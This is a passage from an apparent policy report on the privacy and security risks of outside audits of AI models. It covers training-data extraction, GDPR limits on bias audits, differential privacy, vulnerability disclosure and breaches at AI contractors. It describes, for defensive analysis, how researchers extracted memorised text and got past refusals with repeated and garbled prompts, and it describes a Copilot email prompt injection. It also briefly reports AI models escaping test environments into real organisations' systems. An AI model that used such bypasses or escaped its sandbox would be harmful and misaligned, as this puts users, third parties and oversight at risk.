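A developer can choose to share its own trade secrets and accept the consequences, but it can't make that choice about personal data for its users, let alone for strangers whose information is in its training data. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor helps protect their data, but it doesn't amount to their consent or by itself make the sharing lawful.

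Employees are the only people in the table whom the auditor is likely to meet, and they often need protection from the developer itself. For example, an engineer who tells an auditor that managers ignored a warning needs protection from those managers. An ordinary confidentiality agreement stops the auditor from telling outsiders what the engineer said, but may still let the auditor tell the company. The high-assurance audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also expose employees who never agreed to an interview, because auditors would see internal messages.

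### What a model can repeat

In learning to predict text, a model memorises the exact wording of some passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding particular training passages in a model's weights, so that the model gives them very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a passage. In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it outputs the other 50 exactly.

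An outsider without the training text can't run that test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a way around this for the version of ChatGPT then in use. At first the model seemed to leak almost nothing. When they gave it random snippets of web text to continue, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to long copied passages.

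The researchers then asked the model to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions it began producing other text, mostly nonsense but partly copied from its training data. To identify the copied text, they compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. These contained personal details of dozens of people, including an email signature with its owner's contact information.

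The trick didn't work on any other commercial model the researchers tried, but it showed that training the model as a chat assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

More recent models had stronger safeguards but still leaked. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, told it to continue word for word, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers tried many garbled versions of the instruction, with swapped characters and shuffled words. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

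| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of the book recovered almost word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These were the best results for each model under different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models by safety. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. When their 90-day notice period ended in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems.

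A famous novel is also a poor proxy for a private address. The novel is copied and quoted all over the web, and Nasr and colleagues found that models more readily repeat text that occurs many times in the training data. All four models also date from the first half of 2025. The study is good evidence that safeguards of that period did not reliably stop models from reproducing memorised text, but it does not estimate how often a leading model of late 2026 would reveal someone's personal details.

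An auditor with only ordinary access can extract roughly what a determined customer could, but deeper access may expose more. For example, fine-tuning can restore a model's word-for-word recall of copyrighted books, according to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper cited in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). If an auditor's tests do extract personal data, the test records become a new collection of details that should have stayed private.

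### What the dataset adds

An auditor who holds the training data can test for memorisation far more thoroughly. Nasr and colleagues compared testing with and without that data on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model whose training data is public. Among the sequences they examined, the model could complete 5,010 when given the true beginning. An attack that used only random snippets of web text recovered 1,799 of those, or about 36%. An auditor without the dataset could therefore greatly underestimate how much a model leaks. That attack also found 618 sequences that prompting with the true beginnings had missed, so a careful auditor would use both methods.

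But an auditor with access to the dataset also sees everything else in it. Earlier research summarised by Nasr and colleagues found that many language models could complete about 1% of their training data when prompted in this way. Someone who holds the data can read all of it, search for a named person and connect what several sources contain about that person. Datasets may also include licensed or user-specific material that was never public, and Nasr and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies keep their datasets secret.

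An auditor could answer most questions about memorisation without browsing the dataset. It could choose the search terms and the passages to test, have the developer run the searches and tests, and receive only counts and a few examples for checking. This would work less well for finding kinds of sensitive material that nobody had thought to search for.

### The bias-audit dilemma

To find out whether software treats ethnic groups differently, somebody has to know the ethnicity of the people it assesses. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example based on an audit of the Dutch student finance agency. In the example, a government agency uses software to find students who falsely claim to live away from home in order to get a larger grant. The software uses each student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' house. Any of these might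 be closely related to ethnicity, so the software could wrongly flag students from one ethnic group more often than others. Excluding ethnicity from the software's inputs doesn't remove this bias and makes it harder to see.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, even though EU law forbids discrimination on both grounds. An auditor can therefore compare a hiring tool's treatment of men and women under the ordinary privacy rules, but needs an exemption to compare its treatment of ethnic groups.

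Explicit consent can provide the exemption, but van Bekkum argues that organisations often can't obtain valid consent. Consent also creates a statistical problem, because the people who agree to reveal their ethnicity may differ from those who refuse.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally included an exemption that let developers use special-category data to find and correct bias, but only in "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. This left some gaps. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the dating app Breeze in 2023 that it had to correct bias in its algorithm, but the exemption would not have covered Breeze because dating apps are not on the high-risk list.

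The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put a broader rule in a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The exemption now also covers developers of other AI systems and models, and the organisations that use AI systems. For these newcomers, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. The EU's data protection bodies had urged legislators in January to keep such processing strictly necessary and its scope clear, as National Law Review reported. The final text requires strict necessity and sets six conditions:

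- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, protect them.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and duties of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
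- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The fourth condition is a serious obstacle for outside audits. Article 4a names developers and users of AI systems but not auditors, and on a strict reading an independent auditor is an "other party". A looser reading might count an auditor who works inside the developer's systems, on the developer's instructions, as one of the authorised people. It is unclear from the text which reading is correct. It is safest for the developer to run the auditor's test and share only the totals, but then the auditor has to trust the developer to run it honestly.

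### The auditor's own duties

Under the GDPR, an auditor's duties depend on who decides why and how it uses the data. An auditor that acts only on the developer's instructions is a "processor". It must have a written contract with the developer, keep the data secure, and tell the developer about any breach without undue delay. When the work ends, it must delete or return the data.

An auditor that decides for itself what to examine is more likely to be a "controller", which has heavier duties. A controller needs its own legal basis for using the data, and a further exemption for special categories of data. It must inform the people concerned unless an exception applies, such as when contacting them would take disproportionate effort. It must also report a breach to the data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

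In both roles, the auditor may use the data only for the stated purpose and should hold no more than that purpose requires. Complying with the law is easier for an auditor who takes instructions from the company being audited, but this conflicts with the independence that auditing depends on. A contract can reduce the conflict by leaving the developer in control of the personal data while giving the auditor control of the test design and the conclusions.

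### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The hardest recent example comes from a copyright lawsuit in which OpenAI resisted a court order. The judges had to decide whether outsiders may read a large number of private conversations to find the few relevant ones, a question auditors also face.

The New York Times and other publishers claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, then agreed with OpenAI on 20 million. OpenAI began removing identifying details from the sample. In October, the publishers demanded all 20 million conversations, but OpenAI wanted to search them and hand over only those related to the publishers' work.

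Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all 20 million de-identified conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the three protections he relied on: the limit of 20 million, the de-identification, and an existing protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence.

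In its objection to Wang's order, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to match their requests, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI described this as a concession that more than 99.99% were irrelevant, which Wang disputed. OpenAI also argued that removing names doesn't eliminate the intrusion, because people tell ChatGPT about their immigration status, finances and relationships.

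De-identification also doesn't guarantee anonymity. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search histories of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. The comparison has limits, since AOL released its data publicly and the court was releasing OpenAI's to litigants under a protective order. But it shows that restricting who sees such data matters at least as much as removing names.

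OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting to limit the evidence against it. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. Other developers have been less protective. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic, in a case brought by music publishers, had offered to produce an entire sample of 5 million records.

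An auditor should be wary of OpenAI's proposed compromise. Searching first would have kept nearly all users' conversations private, but it would also have let OpenAI decide what its examiners saw. In a safety audit, a search for words such as "bomb" would miss a harmful conversation that used a code word. The auditor could instead choose the search terms and check a small random sample of the conversations that did not match.

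The court case also had a judge to protect users' privacy, which a private audit lacks. OpenAI cited a 1987 appeal ruling that protecting outsiders' privacy falls heavily on the trial judge, because the people whom disclosure may harm are usually not in court. Users are also absent from audit negotiations. The developer may try to protect their privacy, but it can also use that privacy as a convenient reason to refuse access.

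### Giving the auditor less data

Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, an organisation should use no more personal data than its purpose requires. The simplest way to follow it is to remove fields. An auditor of a hiring tool can usually do without applicants' phone numbers. Removing postcodes would also protect applicants, but the auditor could no longer tell whether the tool was using postcode as a substitute for ethnicity.

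**Sampling** exposes fewer people's data but makes the result less certain. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants from an ethnic majority and 40% from a minority, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the auditor samples 200 applicants from each group, chance alone will typically shift the measured gap by about 5 points. With 2,000 from each, the typical shift is about 1.6 points. Small samples are even worse for finding rare events. By the publishers' estimate in the OpenAI case, a sample of 20,000 conversations would contain at most about one relevant conversation.

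**Pseudonymisation** replaces names and other identifiers with codes. It barely reduces the accuracy of an audit of hiring decisions recorded in a table, because the auditor can still count outcomes and follow one applicant through several stages. It works less well on conversations, where a user may mention an employer, an illness and a home town in a single message. Removing all such details can destroy the evidence. For example, an auditor testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign-sounding names needs to see the names. Codes also do little to protect employees if only three people worked on the project under discussion.

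Pseudonymised data usually remain personal data under the GDPR, at least for anyone who could realistically identify the people they describe. Data that nobody could realistically trace to a person are anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't apply to them.

**Differential privacy** protects people by adding random noise to published results, so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

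P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.5, for example, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

In the hiring tool example, each group has 200 applicants, and the tool selects 100 from the majority and 80 from the minority. The group sizes are public, and the auditor wants to hide whether the tool selected any particular applicant. Changing one applicant's result changes one of the two counts by 1, so a standard method adds noise to each count from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, and the noise usually shifts each count by only a few applicants.

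Suppose the noise is −3 for the majority and +2 for the minority. The auditor publishes 97 and 82, which give selection rates of 48.5% and 41%. The published results still show a gap, but it is 7.5 percentage points instead of 10.

If the minority had only 20 applicants and the tool selected 8 of them, the same noise would raise that count to 10. The published rate would be 50%, and the tool would appear to favour the minority slightly. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) that the noise adds to the gap.

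| Applicants in each group | ε | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 0.5 | 2 points |
| 200 and 200 | 0.1 | 10 points |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.1 | 1 point |
| 200 and 20 | 0.5 | 14 points |

Differential privacy therefore makes an audit's figures only slightly less accurate for large groups but much less accurate for small ones, which are often the groups a bias audit most needs to examine. Hiding applicants' ethnicity as well as their results would take more noise, because moving one person between groups can change both groups' counts and sizes.

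The privacy guarantee also weakens as the auditor asks more questions. If an auditor asks ten questions about the same people at ε = 0.5 each, the combined guarantee may be as weak as ε = 5, which would allow a result to be about 148 times as likely with one version of a record as with another. The method suits a fixed set of statistics better than an investigation in which the auditor chooses each question based on the previous answer.

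The protection that noise provides also depends on who adds it. If the auditor adds it just before publication, readers of the report learn little about any individual, but anyone who breaks into the auditor's computers can still get the original records. If the developer adds it first, the auditor never holds those records, but it can't easily check whether an unfavorable gap shrank because of the noise or because the developer altered the counts. A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment, could do the calculation where neither the auditor nor the developer can reach it.

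## Vulnerabilities, credentials and breaches at outside parties

An auditor that receives no trade secrets or personal data can still hold vulnerability information, which is anything that shows how to get past an AI system's safeguards or break into the computers around it. Developers give auditors some of this information, and auditors produce much of the rest, even in ordinary black-box tests, because their job is to find out how a model fails. Auditors then have to store what they find safely.

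### What vulnerability information includes

| Kind | Example | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untested safeguards | A note that the developer tested its weapons filter only on single messages, never on long conversations | A promising place to attack |
| Working bypasses | A prompt that gets past the filter | A method ready to use |
| Threat models | The developer's list of the attackers and attacks it has prepared for | The attacks missing from the list |
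| Evaluation results | A record that the model completes most steps of a simulated break-in | Knowledge of which crimes the model could help with |

Much of the information an auditor gathers about vulnerabilities would be a weak trade secret or none at all, but it saves an attacker work. Suppose an auditor spends three weeks testing a model and finds that its filter for questions about explosives fails when the user spreads the question over ten messages. The auditor's log contains thousands of failed attempts and one success. Anyone who steals the log can copy the successful attempt without repeating the failures. The developer may not lose any customers to a rival, but the public is at greater risk until the developer fixes the filter.

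Threat models and evaluation results can stay useful to an attacker after the developer fixes a particular bypass, because the developer may reuse the same safeguards in its next model.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let an auditor into the developer's systems. If they give access to a helpful-only model with its filters switched off, someone who stole them wouldn't need to bypass safeguards to misuse the model.

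### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers usually handle software weaknesses through coordinated disclosure. They report a weakness privately to whoever can fix it and publish the details later, often after 90 days. By then most users should have the fix, so publication helps other programmers avoid the mistake without helping attackers much.

This works well for software because a bug is usually in a particular piece of code. Mozilla, for example, said it used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Some weaknesses in AI services are just as easy to locate, such as the interface features that revealed the width of OpenAI's models.

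A jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, is harder to fix. No single line of code is at fault, so the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter. Either fix may miss a reworded version of the prompt or block harmless requests. For example, Ahmed and colleagues' method of extracting books still worked on some systems when their notice period ended. A researcher can then either publish a method that still works or keep quiet about a weakness that others may find.

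It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked, because a model's answers vary and a bypass may succeed on only some attempts. Suppose one succeeds 3% of the time and a repair cuts this to 0.3%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tried 100 times had a 95% chance of at least one success before the repair and has a 26% chance after it. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is back to 95%. The attack now takes ten times as many attempts but still works, so the developer and the auditor could reasonably disagree about whether it's safe to publish the bypass.

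The same weakness may affect several companies' models. Casper and colleagues noted that some attack prompts developed on openly available models also worked on closed ones. An auditor that tells only its own client leaves the other developers' users exposed. Telling every developer protects more people, but it also spreads knowledge of the method, and the client may object to its rivals learning about its faults. Nobody can repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

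Some findings are dangerous capabilities rather than faults. If an auditor discovers that a model can hack well enough to help attack a power grid, the developer may have no patch to offer, and the grid's operators may be the people who most need a warning. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and auditors work out procedures for handling discoveries of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and accidental exposure. They think AI auditing could adapt the disclosure rules that security researchers already use.

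Slow repairs also increase the number of unfixed weaknesses that a breach at an auditor could expose. An auditor that finds two serious weaknesses a month will hold details of about six unfixed ones at any time if each repair takes three months, and about 24 if each takes a year.

### RUSI's seven risk categories

Hurel and colleagues' RUSI paper sorts the security risks of giving outsiders access to a closed model into seven categories:

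- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights or distills the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor or removing its safety controls.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets an unaltered model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material becomes visible through a mistake or poor protection.
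- **Credential compromise:** an attacker obtains and uses an outsider's login.
- **Access persistence:** an outsider's access stays open after the agreed period, and an attacker takes advantage of it.

The paper describes "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. In its example, a criminal used Anthropic's coding tool to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations.

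Manipulation changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a jailbreak normally lasts for only one session. But an auditor would normally alter a separate copy, so customers would be affected only if the developer put that copy into service or an attacker used the auditor's access to reach the public version.

The jailbreak category also includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send private data to an outside server. An audit that connects a model to email, documents or other tools makes the same kind of attack possible.

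Stolen credentials can lead to any of the other harms. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The tokens let them take large amounts of data from Drift's customers without breaking into each company separately, and they searched that data for more passwords and keys. An attacker who stole an auditor's token for a developer's test system could use it in the same way.

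### What the Access–Risk Matrix compares

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps considerably but isn't the main route, and "low" means it helps only slightly or indirectly. The table shows the five of the paper's eight types of access that matter most for comparing audits, with a dash where the paper gives no rating.

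| Risk | Querying the model | Reading weights and other internals | Changing weights and other internals | Holding training data | Holding evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Jailbreak | High | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
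| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – | – |

The paper gives **querying** a high rating for jailbreaks because attackers carry them out by sending prompts. It gives a medium rating for theft because someone could distill the model by collecting a very large number of answers. It gives no rating for manipulation because queries don't change the weights.

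**Reading weights** is rated high for theft because anyone who can read all the weights may be able to copy them. Accidental exposure is also rated high, since one wrongly configured storage account could make the weight file public. Reading the internals can help an attacker design a jailbreak, but many jailbreaks don't require this, which fits the medium rating. The paper doesn't rate access persistence here, plausibly because a thief needs to copy the weights only once and would still have the copy after the account is closed.

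**Changing weights** has more high ratings than any other type of access. Someone who can fine-tune a model can train it to stop refusing, or plant a backdoor that later tests may not detect. If the access stays open, they can keep making changes. The rating for theft is only medium, perhaps because an auditor can often fine-tune a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

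**Holding training data** gets a high rating for capability reconstruction. The row also covers the developer's data pipelines and its techniques for making the model behave as intended, which the paper calls "the blueprint". Someone who stole this material would still have to pay for the computing power to train a model.

These ratings show why black-box, grey-box and white-box access can't simply be ranked from least to most dangerous. An auditor with full training data but no access to the weights could give away the developer's methods but could not alter its model. An auditor who can only fine-tune the model could alter it but could reveal little about those methods.

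### How much weight the ratings can bear

Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix in three online workshops between October and December 2025. They consulted 39 experts, in the workshops or individually, including engineers, auditors, security specialists and people from leading AI companies. Members of the group and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project and has a commercial interest in how much access auditors get, though the paper says its views are not necessarily Google's.

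The ratings combine academic research, public incidents and the experts' opinions. The paper calls them indicative and open to change, and gives no formula for them. It acknowledges that some of the risks are hypothetical and proposes checking the matrix against data from real audits. This would help, since experts can agree about a risk that almost never occurs.

A "high" rating describes how much the access would contribute to an attack if somebody attempted one. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much risk an additional auditor creates. For example, the matrix rates querying high for jailbreaks, but anyone with a customer account can already try to jailbreak a public model, so giving an auditor the same access adds very little risk.

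Jailbreaking is a smaller concern if the auditor receives an unmitigated model, which has had its safeguards removed and will answer almost anything. The main danger is then that someone else gains access to it. A compromised login to such a model deserves a different rating from a compromised login to the public version, but the matrix has no separate row for unmitigated models, so its medium rating for credential compromise covers both.

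The matrix gives evaluation data a medium rating for jailbreaks, which is reasonable for a table of test scores. But a list of tested bypasses that the developer hasn't yet fixed would be a main route for the attack, and so would count as high under the paper's definition. A developer using the matrix should therefore ask exactly what the auditor's file contains.

### Copies that Meta could not recall

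In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA, a language model still under development, to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta hadn't intended to make it public. Hurel and colleagues quote a letter from two US senators, who wrote that Meta had released the model without restricting access to its data, software or weights.

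Meta lost control of the model. Anyone with suitable computers could run LLaMA or remove its safeguards by training it further, and Meta could not delete the copies. The paper classes the case as accidental exposure and attributes it to human and technical errors and weak protections. That explanation is incomplete, because somebody also put the files on BitTorrent. Meta had chosen who could have the model but relied on every recipient to keep it private.

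Hurel and colleagues say the researchers received the model for safety and security work, which makes this the closest of the cases here to a leak by an auditor. But they don't say who posted the model, and a researcher with a copy isn't necessarily auditing it under an agreement with the developer. The case most clearly shows why the form of access matters, since Meta could have closed the researchers' accounts if they had worked with LLaMA on its own servers.

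### An open folder at an Anthropic contractor

A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder open to outsiders. The folder contained guidance on which websites workers could use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Business Insider reported this, probably in July 2025. Hurel and colleagues give that date in a footnote, and it appears in the article's web address, but they give July 2024 in their main text.

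A rival could have learned from the folder part of how Anthropic chooses data, though not how to build a model. Business Insider found no evidence that anyone had misused it. The paper gives the case as an example of access persistence because an attacker could have kept returning to the folder unnoticed, but the case fits accidental exposure better. The paper recommends that old accounts expire automatically, which would not have helped here because nobody needed an account to open the folder.

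### The Mercor breach

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. A supplier like this can learn a good deal about its customers' plans, such as which skills they want their next models to have. Hackers broke into Mercor when its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

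The attack began with LiteLLM, a free tool that many programmers use to connect their software to AI services. The hacking group TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM to collect login details from companies that installed it. Programmers normally download the tool millions of times a day, so the code could spread widely even though it was removed within hours of being discovered. Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected.

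A separate extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reported in early April that it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data and that Mercor had not answered questions about the gang's claims.

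It is even less clear whether the hackers learned how Mercor's customers train their models. According to Nolan, reports that the hackers had taken customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) said the attack had exposed training methods. So did OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. However, AI wrote that summary, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

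Mercor later said an internal investigation had found a "very limited" effect on customer and contractor data, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Both sides had a reason to misrepresent the breach, since Lapsus$ wanted its theft to sound valuable and Mercor was trying to raise money.

The customers' reactions provide some independent evidence, but it is mixed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations and remained customers, perhaps because they found little damage or because Mercor was hard to replace. The Next Web reported a class action covering more than 40,000 people whose personal data Mercor held.

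The breach didn't stop Mercor's growth. By July it was telling investors that it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of nine months earlier (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Its chief executive said annualised revenue had doubled to $2 billion in four months. Developers therefore can't assume that the fear of losing business will make an outside company protect their data well. A small auditor might suffer more from a breach, because it depends heavily on developers trusting it with secrets, but this hasn't been tested.

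### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for a general release. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could strengthen their defences. A small group of other people reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced it.

Quiroz-Gutierrez, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes how the group gained access. The group met in a private Discord chat. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's systems. The group guessed where to find Mythos Preview online, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, that information included how Anthropic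 named its earlier models.

The Next Web reported that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the group had access. How the group got in is less certain. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It told CBS News that it had detected no breach beyond those systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

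The group was still using Mythos Preview regularly when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, but Bloomberg did not say that the group had taken the model's weights. Its members had reportedly asked the model only for simple things such as websites, partly to avoid attention, and had not used it for cyberattacks. Criminals with the same access could have done far more harm, even without the weights.

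In this case, knowing how the company names its models apparently helped turn limited access into access to a restricted model, even though such knowledge is almost useless to a rival and isn't a weakness in itself. This supports Hurel and colleagues' warning that harmless-looking material can help an attacker reach something more valuable. It also means a developer can't judge the risk from one outsider in isolation, because an attacker can combine what several outsiders know.

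David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Bloomberg blamed a contractor's worker rather than someone at the 40 companies, but the arithmetic supports Lindner's general point. If each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 0.6% for a team of six, 10% for 100 people and 86% for 2,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the number of people matters greatly at any plausible rate.

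In 2026, poorly isolated test environments allowed models to get out of cybersecurity tests and into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three such cases in July (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*) and a fourth by September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

### Breaches at accounting firms

Financial auditors have handled other companies' secrets for much longer than AI auditors have, but large accounting firms have still suffered breaches. The Guardian reported in 2017 that hackers had entered Deloitte's email system, which held correspondence with clients, through an administrator's account that needed only a password. Deloitte confirmed the attack and said that it had affected very few clients.

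In 2023, a criminal group called Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. PwC and EY, two of the world's largest accounting firms, were among the users affected. According to Nolan, the campaign hit hundreds of organisations and nearly 100 million people, and extortion attempts continued for months. As with LiteLLM, one flaw in a shared tool let attackers reach many companies and their clients.

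These firms were breached despite having professional duties of confidentiality, large budgets and strong reasons to protect their reputations. The comparison with AI auditors is loose, though. A global accounting firm has many thousands of employees and clients, which gives attackers far more ways in than they would have at a small AI auditor. But the small auditor may have nobody whose main job is security.

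### What the record says about AI auditors

None of these cases shows an AI auditor leaking a developer's secrets. Mercor and the owner of the open folder supplied data or labour for training. The contractor in the Mythos case worked for Anthropic, but the reports don't describe it as an auditor. Hurel and colleagues say that their examples aren't necessarily specific to outside evaluations. The group they assembled included several auditors and was looking for this kind of risk, so its failure to cite an auditor leak suggests that no well-known public case existed by early 2026.

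That is weak evidence that auditors are safe. Audit contracts are confidential, and there is no comprehensive system for reporting misuse or exploitation of AI models. An auditor that discovered a leak might tell only the developer, and neither would want to publicise it. Some leaks may also go unnoticed, such as when something an evaluator said at dinner helps a rival avoid a failed experiment.

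Even a perfect record would be too short to show that the risk is low. Suppose auditors had completed 30 audits involving sensitive material, and it was certain that none had led to a leak. The true risk could still be as high as 10% per audit. At that risk, there is about a 4% chance that 30 audits in a row would produce no leaks.

The breaches at contractors are better evidence of how leaks happen than of how often auditors would cause them. An auditor can install the same compromised software as Mercor, leave a folder open, or employ someone who misuses a login. But auditors and contractors hold different amounts and kinds of material. Mercor had around 400 full-time employees and a large network of paid experts, while METR has six people working inside Anthropic. The smaller group gives attackers fewer people to target, but it may know much more about weaknesses that Anthropic has yet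 to fix.

Past audits also involved much less access than developers are now beginning to allow, and most evaluators held few secrets that could leak. METR's team at Anthropic started work only in October 2026, and its record is too short to show whether auditors with that much access can keep confidential information secure.

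## Whether leaks from audits would worsen races between developers or states

If an auditor leaked a developer's secrets, the harm might not stop with the developer. A rival that learned something useful could speed up, the developer could rush to stay ahead, and both might take less care over safety. The argument that audits could worsen an AI race in this way has five steps:

1. Audits give more people access to sensitive knowledge.
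2. Some of that knowledge reaches rivals.
3. It helps them catch up, or shows them how far ahead or behind they are.
4. Rivals that are close together, or know that they are, cut back on safety.
5. Audits can therefore make an AI disaster more likely.

The whole argument can be weak even if each step is plausible, so every step needs its own evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one audit in 20 led to a leak, one leak in four reached a rival that could use it, and half of those rivals changed their plans as a result. Only one audit in 160 would then affect a race, although a single leak could still do great harm.

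### From the auditor to a rival

Any audit that goes beyond public information gives someone new access, though developers already share secrets with outsiders. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, the specialists they hire to try to break into their systems. An AI auditor may see training methods and unfixed weaknesses that a financial auditor would not.

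*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for government oversight of advanced AI, suggested limiting the spread of information that developers report to officials. Officials would request only what they clearly needed, have a policy on how long to keep it, and share it with few people. These limits would also suit private auditors.

To worsen a race, a leak also has to reach someone who can use it. A training recipe is worth little to a company that can't afford to train a large model. A criminal could sell the recipe to a company that can, but a buyer in the United States or the EU would risk a lawsuit. A buyer elsewhere might worry less about being sued. There is no well-known public case of an auditor leaking a developer's secrets, so the evidence that leaks reach people who can use them comes from cases involving suppliers and developers' own staff.

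The effect of a leak depends on what the rival learns. It might learn how capable the developer is, for example from an unreleased model's test scores, or it might acquire know-how, such as the training method behind those scores. Knowing the scores doesn't enable a rival to match them, but it may change how much risk the rival is willing to take.

### A model of racing teams

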